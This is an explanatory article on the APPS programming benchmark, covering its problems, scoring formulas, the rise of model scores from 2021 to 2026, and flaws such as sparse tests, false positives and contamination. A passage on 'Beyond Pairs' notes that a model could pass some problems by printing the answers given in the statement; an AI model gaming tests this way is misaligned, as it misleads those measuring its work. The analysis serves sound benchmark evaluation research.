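# APPS: Hendrycks et al.'s benchmark of AI coding competence

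## What APPS asks of a model and how it scores the answer

APPS (Automated Programming Progress Standard) is a benchmark for AI models that write computer programs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models with one another and over time. APPS contains 10,000 programming problems written in ordinary prose. The model reads a problem and writes a Python program, and a script then runs the program on prepared inputs and checks the output. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) released a first version in May of that year and later presented the benchmark at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. Eight of the eleven authors worked at UC Berkeley.

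Earlier datasets set narrower tasks. SPoC, which Kulal and colleagues built in 2019, gave the model a line-by-line description of a C++ program, so the work was close to translation. CONCODE paired Java code with docstrings, the short comments that programmers attach to a function. The docstrings averaged 14.7 words, and one reads "Convert mixed case to underscores." CONCODE had no test cases, which pair an input with the output a correct program must give, so its creators compared the text of the generated code with a reference answer instead of running it. SPoC did have test cases, but only 677 exercises. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted every exercise to have a full problem description as input, a whole program as output, and tests. They compared this to the way companies assess job candidates.

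### Competitions and online judges

APPS takes its problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, and its rules follow theirs. In the usual contest, as Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, individuals or teams have about three hours to write programs that solve as many of 5 to 10 problems as possible. Each problem statement includes a few example inputs and outputs. Hidden tests decide the result, and wrong submissions incur a penalty.

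An online judge is software that marks submitted programs. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) traces such systems back to Stanford University in 1961 and divides their work into submission, assessment and scoring. Kattis, one of the sites that supplied problems for APPS, describes its procedure in *How judging is done*. The judge compiles the program and runs it on a test case. A program that takes too long gets the verdict "Time Limit Exceeded", even if the idea behind it is correct. A crash gets "Run Time Error", and a program that finishes with incorrect output gets "Wrong Answer".

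Contests turn these verdicts into scores in different ways, and APPS has both an all-or-nothing measure and one that gives partial credit. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, marks a solution as either correct or incorrect, while the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for secondary school pupils, gives partial scores.

### The dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues scraped problems from Codeforces, Kattis, AtCoder, Codewars and similar sites in late 2020 and early 2021. They wrote a separate parser for each site, converted images of equations into LaTeX (a text notation for mathematics), dropped problems that depended on figures, and removed near-duplicates by comparing the wording of the problem statements. Graduate and undergraduate students on the team then spent six months cleaning up the result. The team counted 131,777 test cases and 232,421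 solutions by human programmers. The average problem is 293 words long.

Half of the problems are for training and half for testing. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the split to maximize the number of test cases in the test half, where problems average 21.2 each. By subtraction, the training problems average only about five. The number also varies a good deal from problem to problem. In a workshop poster on an earlier version of the dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues reported a mean of 20.6 test cases per problem but a median of 10.

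Every source site had its own difficulty scale, which Hendrycks et al. reduced to three levels. On Kattis, for example, a rating below 3 meant introductory, 3 to 5 meant interview, and above 5 meant competition.

| Level | Intended standard | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Most programmers with one or two years' experience | 2,639 | 1,000 |
| Interview | A technical job interview | 2,000 | 3,000 |
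| Competition | The most advanced school and college contests | 361 | 1,000 |

Counting the vowels in a string is a typical introductory problem. In one interview problem, Mahmoud and Ehab take turns subtracting from a whole number *n*. Mahmoud moves first and may subtract only even numbers, Ehab may subtract only odd ones, and whoever cannot move loses. The program has to name the winner if both play perfectly. If *n* is even, Mahmoud wins by subtracting all of it. If *n* is odd, any move by Mahmoud leaves an odd number, and Ehab wins by subtracting all of that. The hard part is working out that a five-line program checking whether *n* is even is enough.

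Competition-level problems are about as hard as those set at the ICPC or the IOI. Hendrycks and colleagues also print a graph problem that gives a fair idea of contest work, though they don't name its level. The input is a network of points joined by one-way links. The program must find a subset of the points in which each point has exactly one incoming and one outgoing link, counting all the links within the subset and no others, or report that no such subset exists.

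Three-fifths of the test problems are at the interview level, so an overall APPS score depends mostly on that level. The training set has the fewest problems at the hardest level, competition, with only 361.

Answers come in two formats. In the call-based format, the model usually receives starter code, such as the first line of a function, and the finished function must return the answer. One such problem, about a laser beam in a room with mirrored walls, supplies the header of a function that takes the length of a wall and the point where the beam first hits. The model has to copy the starter code into its answer because the script runs only what the model writes. The standard input format generally has no starter code. The program reads its data as text and prints the result, as it would on Codeforces.

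### One problem worked through

Codeforces' *A. Even Substrings* is a short problem in the standard input format. The input is a string of up to 65,000 digits, each from 1 to 9. The task is to count the substrings, or unbroken runs of digits, that form an even number. The answer for 1234 is 6, because 12, 2, 1234, 234, 34 and 4 are even.

Hendrycks et al. gave this problem to the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They had first trained it further on Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then fine-tuned it, or trained it on examples of the task, using the training half of APPS. GPT-2 wrote a program with two nested loops. The outer loop picks where a substring starts, and the inner loop picks where it ends. The program converts each substring to a whole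 number and adds one to the count if the number is even.

This is correct but slow. A string of 65,000 digits has about 2.1 billion substrings, most of them thousands of digits long, and Codeforces allows half a second. A better program would use the fact that whether a number is even depends only on its last digit. If the digit in position *i* is even, then exactly *i* even substrings end there, so the program can add up the positions of the even digits in one pass. For 1234, the even digits are in positions 2 and 4, and 2 + 4 = 6.

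GPT-2's program nevertheless passed all 18 of its test cases in APPS, which suggests that those cases contained only short strings.

### Test case average and strict accuracy

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the test results into two scores. Suppose that there are *P* problems, and that the model's program for problem *p* gives the right output on *m<sub>p</sub>* of its *C<sub>p</sub>* test cases. Then

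$$\text{test case average} = \frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{m_1}{C_1} + \frac{m_2}{C_2} + \dots + \frac{m_P}{C_P}\right)$$

$$\text{strict accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of problems with } m_p = C_p}{P}$$

The first formula averages the share of test cases that the program passes on each problem. The second counts only the problems on which the program passes every test case.

If a model's programs pass 4 of 4, 9 of 10 and 0 of 2 tests on three problems, its test case average is (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3, or 63.3%, and its strict accuracy is 1/3, or 33.3%. Both scores weight every problem equally, however many tests it has. Pooling the tests would instead give 13 of 16, or 81%.

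Strict accuracy is the ICPC rule, and Hendrycks et al. compare it in their poster to marking in a coding interview. They added the softer score because programs often handle ordinary inputs but fail on unusual ones, and because strict accuracy could hide progress while models were weak. The best of these models solved about 1% of the test problems.

Strict accuracy is the better guide to whether a model can solve the problems, because test case average can give credit to programs that solve nothing. On a problem whose answer is always "YES" or "NO", a program that prints "YES" every time may pass half of the tests. The paper's results hint at this distortion. The smallest model, GPT-2 0.1B, had a higher test case average on interview problems than on introductory ones (6.93% against 5.64%), although it fully solved a smaller share of the interview problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021),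 in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, ignored test case average when they ran Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, on APPS two months later.

### Scores for several attempts

A language model can produce a different program each time it runs, so researchers may give it several attempts at a problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of the model's *k* attempts passes every test. Pass@1 is the same as strict accuracy with a single attempt.

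The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate *k* programs per problem and see whether any of them passes. The result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues, who took the measure from Kulal and colleagues, instead generated a larger number *n* of programs for each problem, counted the number *c* that passed every test, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

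The denominator counts the ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*, and the numerator counts the ways to choose *k* wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random batch of *k* contains no correct program, and subtracting it from one gives the chance that at least one is correct. The symbol in front of the brackets means the average over all problems.

With 10 programs, 2 of them correct, and *k* = 5, there are 252 possible batches, and 56 of these contain no correct program. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. Treating each attempt as having a 20% chance of success would give 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that they wrote, they used 200 programs per problem and values of *k* up to 100. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), on code generation by several cooperating AI agents, still uses their estimator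 for its main results.

Computing pass@*k* requires checking all *k* programs against the hidden tests, which neither contestants nor a user without tests can do. A high pass@1000 shows that the model often produced a correct program within a thousand attempts, but it doesn't show whether the model could have identified that program.

Li and colleagues devised n@k to deal with this when they evaluated AlphaCode, a system for solving contest problems. Here *n*, unlike in the formula above, is the number of programs submitted to the hidden tests out of the *k* that the model generates. To choose them, the system may use only what a contestant would have, such as the example tests in the problem statement. Under 10@1000, for instance, a model writes a thousand programs, and the system discards those that fail the examples and submits ten of the rest. The problem counts as solved if any of the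 ten passes every hidden test. The limit on submissions stands in for the contest penalty. Pass@k is the special case k@k, in which the system submits every program, so it is an upper bound for any selection method.

Two APPS scores are comparable only if they allow the same number of attempts and the same number of submissions.

### Why the authors rejected BLEU

Running programs takes more work than comparing texts, and for years researchers had scored generated code with BLEU. This machine translation measure rates an output by how many short sequences of words it shares with a reference text. Hendrycks and colleagues tried it on APPS by comparing each generated program with every human solution to the same problem and keeping the highest score.

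BLEU scores rose as the problems got harder, although the models solved fewer of them. GPT-2 0.1B scored 26.8 on introductory problems, 29.7 on interview problems and 30.2 on competition problems. GPT-Neo 2.7B, a much larger open model, scored 27.1, 29.1 and 29.3. GPT-2 0.1B therefore had the higher BLEU score on interview and competition problems, even though GPT-Neo 2.7B solved nearly three times as many problems overall.

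The gaps between the two models' BLEU scores are all under one point, which is probably too small to rank them. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a study of six such measures on two other Python datasets, found that a difference of less than 2 points may not be statistically significant, and that on some datasets even a gap of just under 5 points may not match human judgement. The safer reading of the APPS figures is that BLEU could not distinguish the two models, which is reason enough not to use it.

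Chen and colleagues came to a similar view after computing BLEU for Codex's programs on HumanEval and finding that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. The problem is that a correct program can be written in countless ways and may share almost no text with the reference solution, while a program that copies the reference except for one wrong sign will score very well even though it fails.

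### What a high score would show

Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that a model that did well on APPS would show an ability to use data structures and programming techniques flexibly, interpret varied specifications correctly, follow instructions and "understand human intent".

The first parts of this fit the test. Many graph problems require a model to choose a suitable way to store the graph, and it has to find the actual task in a long statement that often includes an irrelevant story. The claim about intent is harder to accept. An APPS problem specifies the program's input and required output, usually with examples. People who ask for software seldom do that, and much of the programmer's work is to find out what they left unsaid. APPS includes very little of that work, and no changes to large existing programs, which take up much of a working programmer's time.

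Hendrycks et al. also wanted a benchmark that would "cleanly separate" models from expert humans, since models had already overtaken people on some language tests. Yet the main text of the paper reports no measured human score. The 232,421 human solutions show that people can solve such problems, but not what share one programmer would solve in a fixed time or how many failed attempts came first. The only basis for comparing models with people is the description of the three difficulty levels. This was enough in 2021, when the models failed almost everything that a programmer with a year or two of experience could be expected to do. If a model solved, say, 40% of the competition problems, the description would not be enough to determine whether an expert would do better or worse.

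## How scores rose from 2021 to 2026

### The first results

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four models. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 and the open model GPT-Neo 2.7B on the 5,000 training problems. They could not fine-tune GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released its weights, so they put two solved examples in front of each test problem. Running GPT-3 on the whole test set cost about $500.

GPT-Neo did best, solving 56 of 5,000 problems. Its strict accuracy was 3.90% on introductory problems, 0.57% on interview problems and 0.00% on competition problems. The larger GPT-2 solved 34 problems and the smaller one 20. GPT-3 solved three. Two of these required little more than coding a stated formula, and the third was the game between Mahmoud and Ehab. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GPT-3 may have memorized the solution to the game or made a lucky guess from the wording.

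GPT-3 did poorly despite having about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-Neo, partly because it made more syntax errors. About 59% of its programs for introductory problems contained an error, such as a missing colon or bad indentation, that stops Python from running the program at all, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's. Hendrycks and colleagues describe syntax errors as falling exponentially with fine-tuning and model size. Fine-tuning probably mattered more, because even the smallest GPT-2, which was fine-tuned, made fewer such errors than GPT-3. Although nearly all of GPT-Neo's introductory programs were valid Python, fewer than 4% solved the problem.

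Models solved more problems when allowed extra attempts. With five programs per problem, GPT-Neo solved 5.50% of the introductory problems and 0.80% of the interview problems, but still none at the competition level. The smaller GPT-2 solved 1.02% of the test set with five attempts per problem, more than the 0.68% that the larger GPT-2, with 15 times the parameters, solved with one.

The number of attempts also explains why one version of the paper's abstract has GPT-Neo passing about 15% of the test cases of introductory problems and another has 20%. GPT-Neo's test case average on those problems was 14.68% with one attempt and 19.89% with the best of five.

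### Code pretraining and mass sampling

Codex was a 12-billion-parameter GPT model further trained on public code from GitHub. OpenAI did not fine-tune it on APPS, but added one example input and output to each problem as a hint about the format. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 4.14% of the introductory problems, about as many as the fine-tuned GPT-Neo, but it did worse than GPT-Neo on interview problems. OpenAI used a sampling setting suited to many varied attempts, which probably lowered the single-attempt score.

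With 1,000 attempts per problem, Codex solved 25.02% of the introductory problems, 3.70% of the interview problems and 3.23% of the competition problems. When OpenAI ran all the programs on the three example tests and submitted only one that passed, Codex solved 22.78% of the introductory problems, keeping most of the gain from the extra attempts. The 1,000-attempt score on interview problems would have risen from 3.70% to 7.94% if OpenAI had counted programs that gave no wrong answers but ran past the three-second limit.

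DeepMind took the same approach further with AlphaCode. It fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version on APPS, generated up to 50,000 programs per problem, and submitted five that passed the examples. The introductory score was 14.36% with 1,000 programs, 18.18% with 10,000 and 20.36% with 50,000, so a tenfold increase in sampling added three or four percentage points. AlphaCode did better than Codex on the two harder levels, scoring 9.66% and 7.75%. The full system might have scored higher, because DeepMind left out a step that groups similar programs before submission, and APPS lacks some information AlphaCode normally used, such as problem-type tags.

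Sampling many programs per problem could raise even an old model's score. The later CodeRL paper reports that, with 1,000 attempts, GPT-2 1.5B solved 12.32% of the whole test set and Codex solved 7.87%, though GPT-2 had the advantage of being fine-tuned on APPS. More attempts also make it more likely that a wrong program will pass the tests, so these scores are less reliable than single-attempt ones.

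### Training on test results

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce human solutions, whether or not the programs it then writes work. CodeRL, from 2022, added reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs earn numerical rewards and training makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. The model, a version of CodeT5 with 770 million parameters, wrote programs for the training problems. Each program *W* earned a reward according to what happened when it ran:

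$$r(W) = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if } W \text{ does not compile} \\ -0.6 & \text{if } W \text{ crashes} \\ -0.3 & \text{if } W \text{ fails any test} \\ +1.0 & \text{if } W \text{ passes every test} \end{cases}$$

One reward for a whole program is a crude signal, because a single misplaced space can ruin code that is otherwise right. CodeRL refined it in two steps. It first subtracted the reward of a baseline program *W<sub>b</sub>*, which the model wrote by taking the likeliest next token each time (a token is a word or part of a word). An imperfect program could then still count as progress. A second model, the critic, learned to predict test outcomes from the text of a program. Its estimate *q<sub>t</sub>* for the outcome that actually occurred set the share of credit or blame for each token *t*:

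$$\text{weight of token } t = \left(r(W) - r(W_b)\right) \times q_t$$

CodeRL solved 2.69% of the test set in one attempt and 20.98% in 1,000 attempts, ahead of much larger models. Reinforcement learning explains only a little of this. In a direct comparison, CodeT5 solved 2.00% of the problems after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.20% after reinforcement learning, and its score on introductory problems fell from 6.60% to 6.20%. Pretraining had made more difference, since more Python code and a training task closer to writing programs had raised the score of a CodeT5 model of the same size from 1.30% to 2.00%.

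CodeRL also revised its programs. It reused the opening lines of programs that had passed the example tests, and a separate repair model rewrote failed programs using their error messages. Together these steps raised the 1,000-attempt score from 17.78% to 20.98%.

### Selection by self-written tests

Filtering on example tests works only if the problem comes with examples, and many wrong programs pass when there are only a few. In *CODET*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had the model write more tests. These tests may also be wrong, so their method, CodeT, scores programs by agreement. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass.

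Suppose the task is to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, and a third program passes four tests, some of which are wrong. The pair scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the single program scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT submits one of the pair. The method relies on wrong programs usually being wrong in different ways, so it fails when the model misreads the problem in the same way every time.

For APPS, code-davinci-002, a later Codex model, wrote 50 programs per problem. Selecting among them with CodeT raised the single-submission score from 27.2% to 34.6% on introductory problems, from 5.1% to 8.1% on interview problems and from 1.8% to 2.2% on competition problems. Choosing a correct program whenever the 50 included one would have given 59.4%, 23.0% and 12.1%. The better model contributed more than the selection method. Even without CodeT, code-davinci-002 solved more introductory problems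 in one attempt than the first Codex had in 1,000.

### Planning and revision

Later methods relied on models that could criticize and rewrite their own code. CodeChain (2023) prompts a model to divide its programs into small functions, selects representative functions from many attempts, and has the model write new programs that reuse them.

*Planning-Driven Programming* (2024) introduced a workflow called LPW. Before writing any code, the model writes a plan in words and works through it on each example test, noting the intermediate results. If the final result doesn't match the expected output, the model revises the plan. It then writes the program. If the program fails an example, the model compares the program's intermediate values with those it worked out from the plan to find where they differ. Each phase can run for up to 12 rounds, but only the final program goes to the hidden tests.

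With OpenAI's GPT-4o, LPW solved 62.6% of a sample of 139 APPS problems, compared with 41.7% for GPT-4o alone and 53.2% for a rival debugging method. Sampling more programs with the same number of tokens also did worse than LPW. However, LPW used many tokens, about 146,000 per problem as calculated from the paper's ratio of accuracy to token use.

OpenCodePapers, a leaderboard that collects scores from papers, lists LPW's results by level as 87.2% on introductory problems, 65.2% on interview problems and 34.8% on competition problems. The leaderboard is not generally reliable. It lists Codex's 4.14% under GPT-Neo, and it shows CodeChain lowering the WizardCoder model's scores on the two harder levels, apparently because a row was shifted. The CodeChain figures are therefore best left aside. LPW's figures are more believable because they correspond to 41 of 47, 30 of 46 and 16 of 46 problems,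 which add up to 87 of 139, or 62.6%, matching the paper's total.

*ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats programming as a search through a tree of possible steps. At each point the system can choose a strategy, write code, write tests, evaluate a program or repair it, and it concentrates on branches that have scored well. On 150 APPS problems, it solved 44.67% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 41.3% with GPT-4o. It solved only 27.33% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers).

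GPT-4o with no special method scored 41.7% on the LPW sample, but in the ARIADNE experiments it scored between 12.67% and 18.00% with three established multi-agent methods. The two teams must have used problems or testing conditions of very different difficulty, so the lower scores after 2024 do not mean that progress reversed. For the same reason, the one reasoning model's low score is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

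### The scores side by side

All figures are percentages of problems solved. The overall scores for code-davinci-002 are averages of the three levels, weighted by the number of problems.

| System | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All | Programs generated and submitted per problem | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (2021) | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1 | 5,000 |
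| GPT-Neo 2.7B (2021) | 3.90 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 1.12 | 1 | 5,000 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B (2021) | 5.50 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.58 | 5, all submitted | 5,000 |
| Codex 12B (2021) | 4.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Codex 12B (2021) | 25.02 | 3.70 | 3.23 | 7.87 | 1,000, all submitted | 5,000 |
| Codex 12B (2021) | 22.78 | 2.64 | 3.04 | 6.75 | 1,000, filtered on examples, 1 submitted | 5,000 |
| AlphaCode 1B (2022) | 20.36 | 9.66 | 7.75 | 11.42 | 50,000, filtered on examples, 5 submitted | 5,000 |
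| CodeRL 770M (2022) | 7.08 | 1.86 | 0.75 | 2.69 | 1 | 5,000 |
| CodeRL 770M (2022) | 40.00 | 15.67 | 17.90 | 20.98 | 1,000, all submitted | 5,000 |
| code-davinci-002 (2022) | 27.2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 1 | 5,000 |
| code-davinci-002 with CodeT (2022) | 34.6 | 8.1 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 50, chosen by self-written tests, 1 submitted | 5,000 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | – | – | – | 41.7 | 1 | 139 |
| GPT-4o with LPW (2024) | 87.2 | 65.2 | 34.8 | 62.6 | Repeated revision on examples, 1 submitted | 139 |
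| DeepSeek-V3.2 with ARIADNE (2026) | – | – | – | 44.67 | Tree search, 1 submitted | 150 |

The rows from 2024 onwards are hard to compare with the earlier ones. A sample drawn about equally from each level, as LPW's seems to be, has a smaller share of interview problems than APPS and larger shares of the other two levels. This hardly affects LPW's overall score, which would be 63.5% if its three scores were weighted by APPS's actual mix of levels. The small number of problems is a bigger concern. LPW solved 16 of 46 competition problems, so its true competition score could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 49%.

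### New contests

Evidence on stronger models comes from programming contests. Across ten Codeforces contests in December 2021, AlphaCode's average result would have put it just below the middle of the field. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, report that NVIDIA's AI system scored 535.4 of 600 points at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The best human contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. The team ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, without internet access and under the same time limits and maximum of 50 submissions per problem as the contestants. The entry was unofficial, and the organizers did not supervise the run.

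NVIDIA fine-tuned the underlying 550-billion-parameter model on worked solutions written by another model, GLM-5.2. The rest of the method resembles the work on APPS. In each of the first four rounds, the system generated 200 programs per problem and submitted ten that differed from one another. The judge returned a score for each part of the problem, and the model used these scores to write the next batch. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on test inputs it had generated, and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

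Sampling and feedback accounted for much of the score. On the 2025 IOI problems, which the team used for development, the model in the configuration chosen for the live run earned 52.8% of the points, or about 317, with one program per problem. Gold that year required 438.3. The live run in 2026 used up to 760 GPUs, and Ficek and colleagues accept that the comparison was not on equal resources. The margin over the best human was also not entirely secure. Five later runs with the standard version of the method averaged 521.72, but the lowest scored 495.0.

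### How close APPS is to saturation

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the achievable maximum that they no longer distinguish strong models from one another. That maximum may be below 100%, because a faulty test can reject a correct program.

The introductory problems in APPS were probably close to saturated by the end of 2024. LPW solved 41 of 47 with a model that is now old, which left little room for better models to score higher. The sample is small, so the true score could be anywhere from 75% to 94%.

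The interview level was not saturated in 2024, when LPW solved about two thirds of the problems. Stronger models have very likely closed much of that gap, since they now do well on far harder contest problems, but neither LPW's score nor ARIADNE's shows this directly. The overall score is uncertain for the same reason, because it depends mostly on this level.

The direct and indirect evidence differ most at the competition level. LPW's 34.8% is far from saturation. The IOI result points to a much higher score today, although it came from many submissions with feedback and includes partial credit, neither of which strict accuracy with one attempt allows. The 2025 ICPC World Finals are a closer comparison because, like strict accuracy, they gave no partial credit. When Ficek and colleagues gave models one attempt at each of the 12 problems, NVIDIA's general version solved 57.4% on average and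 DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.6%. The World Finals are the hardest round of the ICPC, so the best current models would probably solve well over half of the competition problems in APPS. Some of their solutions might be too slow, though, because APPS requires Python, which runs more slowly than the C++ usually used in contests.

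## Whether a program that passes the tests is correct

A program can pass every stored test and still be wrong, because the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Such a program is a false positive. Faulty tests also sometimes reject correct programs. Even a correct program is poor evidence that a model could solve a new problem if the model memorized the solution.

### Problems with two or three tests

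Many problems in the test half of APPS have far fewer tests than the average of 21.2. An error calculation by Hendrycks and colleagues implies that 890 problems have only two tests and another 765 have three, together a third of the test half. The two-test problems come mainly from Kattis, and the team put them in the test half because there were too few competition problems.

Few APPS problems are thoroughly tested. *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024), a benchmark on which models judge whether programs are correct, needs reliable verdicts, so it kept only problems with more than 20 tests at the introductory level, 80 at the interview level and 40 at the competition level. Of 5,000 problems, 457 met these thresholds.

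Long inputs are also scarce. Li and colleagues point out that Codeforces does not display test cases longer than about 400 characters in full, so a team that scrapes the site misses the largest ones. This probably explains why GPT-2's slow program for *Even Substrings* passed.

### Two error rates

Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand every two-test and three-test problem that GPT-Neo had passed. With two tests, 8 of the 12 passes were false positives. With three tests, 1 of 6 was. The team then divided the false positives by the number of problems that GPT-Neo had not really solved:

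$$\frac{8}{890-4} \approx 0.9\% \qquad \frac{1}{765-5} \approx 0.1\%$$

Both rates are below 1%, and the team concluded that APPS is much less noisy than most human-labelled datasets. Dividing by the number of passes instead gives 67% (8/12) and 17% (1/6).

Dividing the false positives by the number of unsolved problems correctly gives the chance that a wrong program passes. Finding how many of a model's reported solutions are correct requires dividing by the number of passes instead, which gives the chance that a passing program is wrong. Nine false positives in 5,000 problems add only 0.18 percentage points to a score, but GPT-Neo's score was just 1.12%. If the checked passes came from its single-attempt run, at least 9 of its 56 solutions were wrong, and its true score was at most 0.94%.

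The two rates are linked. If a model truly solves a share *s* of the problems, and a wrong program passes with probability *f*, then

$$\text{share of passes that are false} = \frac{(1-s)f}{s+(1-s)f}$$

For GPT-Neo on two-test problems, *s* was 4/890 and *f* was 8/886, so 67% of its passes were false. If *f* stayed the same, a model that truly solved half of these problems would have under 1% false passes. But *f* would probably be higher for that model, because most of a weak model's wrong programs fail any test, whereas a strong model's mistakes are more likely to involve unusual inputs that a small set of tests misses. If *f* were 20%, 17% of the stronger model's passes would be false.

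Li and colleagues measured how often passing programs were wrong for AlphaCode. They randomly picked 50 APPS problems for which their 1-billion-parameter model had produced at least one passing program in 10,000 attempts, and examined one passing program for each. Of these programs, 60% were wrong, and 70% were either wrong or too slow. With a sample of 50, the true share of wrong programs could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. The model may also have written a correct program for some of the same problems, so its true score was not necessarily 60% lower.

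### The effect of more attempts

Extra attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass. Suppose that the answer to a problem is always "YES" or "NO", and that a program guesses at random. It passes two tests with probability 1/4. The chance that at least one of five such programs passes is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \approx 76\%$$

A single random guess passes ten yes-or-no tests with probability 1/1,024, but with 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one pass is still 62%. Guessing is less likely to succeed when one test contains several questions. In *Backspace*, a Codeforces problem that Li and colleagues print, the example test requires four answers, so a random guess passes it only one time in 16.

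*Beyond Pairs* (2026), a paper on training language models, reports that the examples printed in APPS problem statements are identical to hidden tests. If a problem has only two tests, the examples may be the whole set, and a model could then pass by printing the answers given in the problem statement. Any method that filters programs on the examples would also be filtering them on the tests that decide the score, which defeats the purpose of limiting submissions.

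### Competition scores above interview scores

AlphaCode's 1-billion-parameter model solved 7.06% of the competition problems but only 5.24% of the easier interview problems when it submitted five unfiltered programs per problem. Too few tests for the competition problems could explain this.

Some APPS problems do have a shortage of tests. In *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2023) selected source websites by how many tests they provided, which left 2,699 of the 3,000 interview problems but 309 of the 1,000 competition problems. False passes on 19 of the 691 excluded competition problems would account for AlphaCode's higher score at that level.

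Codex's results support the same conclusion. When OpenAI generated 1,000 programs per problem, kept those that passed the examples and submitted one, Codex kept 94% of its 1,000-attempt score on competition problems but only 71% on interview problems. On the competition problems that Codex could pass, a program that passed the examples nearly always passed the hidden tests too, as one would expect if the hidden tests added little to the examples. With one attempt, CodeRL did worse on competition problems than on interview problems, but with 1,000 attempts it did better.

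AlphaCode's own figures are harder to explain by a shortage of tests. With five attempts, GPT-Neo passed no competition problems and Codex passed 0.09%, so a shortage of tests alone does not make these problems easy to pass. AlphaCode's competition score also fell from 7.06% to 4.58% when it chose its five programs from 1,000 by running them on the examples, although this filtering should have raised the score. Too few tests probably do inflate competition scores when models make many attempts, but the 7.06% may have another cause, such as a fault in the filtering or an error in the published table.

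### Correct programs that fail

APPS can reject a correct program, because it compares each output with a single stored answer, while many contest problems accept several. The graph problem described earlier, for example, asks for any suitable subset of the points, so a program that finds a valid subset other than the stored one would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that APPS never rejects a correct program, because its tests come from websites with many users. That assumption is reasonable for the tests on their original sites, but APPS extracts them with its own parsers and does its own comparison of outputs.

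Li and colleagues estimated how common problems with several valid answers are in CodeContests, a dataset they built largely from Codeforces. They looked for tests on which correct human solutions gave different outputs, and concluded that about a quarter of the validation problems were of this kind. The share in APPS may differ, but APPS also draws on Codeforces.

The most thorough audit is in *StepCoder*, by Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), who needed reliable tests for reinforcement learning. They tested and manually reviewed every problem. Some problems lacked inputs, outputs or solutions, and some had solutions that would not run or whose output differed from the expected one. Where outputs differed, they reread the problem statement and either corrected the expected output or dropped the problem.

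The cleaned set, APPS+, contains 7,456 of the original 10,000 problems. Dou and colleagues kept about 78% of the introductory problems and 80% of the interview problems, but only 43% of the competition problems. The removals make it hard to defend the assumption that APPS never rejects a correct program, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, since a problem could be dropped just for lacking a solution.

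APPS+ does not solve the problem of false positives. It averages only three tests per problem, compared with about 13 across all of APPS, so its tests are more likely to be right but also easier to pass by luck. For the same reason, scores on APPS+ and APPS are not comparable.

The software that runs the tests may also cause errors. *RLTF* (2023), another paper on reinforcement learning for code, reports an issue in this part of the APPS code.

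### Memorized solutions

The problems in APPS were public before Hendrycks and colleagues collected them, and many already had solutions online. This created a risk of contamination, which is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. The team argued that memorization could not explain all of the models' performance. Accuracy fell as problems got harder, and they reasoned that a model that only memorized would do equally well at every level.

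Better results on easy problems don't show that a model does more than memorize. Easy problems have shorter solutions, and more people attempt them and post their answers, so a model that had only memorized would also do best on them. Length alone could produce a large difference. If a model recalls each token of a solution with 99% accuracy, it reproduces a 50-token program without error about 61% of the time, but a 300-token program only 5% of the time.

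The team's experiment offers a rough check, because they removed likely contamination from GPT-2's GitHub data but not from GPT-Neo's. They excluded repositories matching words such as "leetcode", "codeforces" and "interview", along with code containing functions that matched the starter code of many APPS problems. GPT-2's accuracy still fell with difficulty, so this pattern can arise without much memorization. But GPT-Neo's accuracy fell with difficulty too, so the pattern cannot show whether a model has memorized solutions.

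GPT-Neo's lead over the larger of the two GPT-2 models came entirely from introductory problems, where it scored 3.90% against 1.30%. It did slightly worse on interview problems. Copied solutions would produce this result, but so might GPT-Neo's larger size or different training data.

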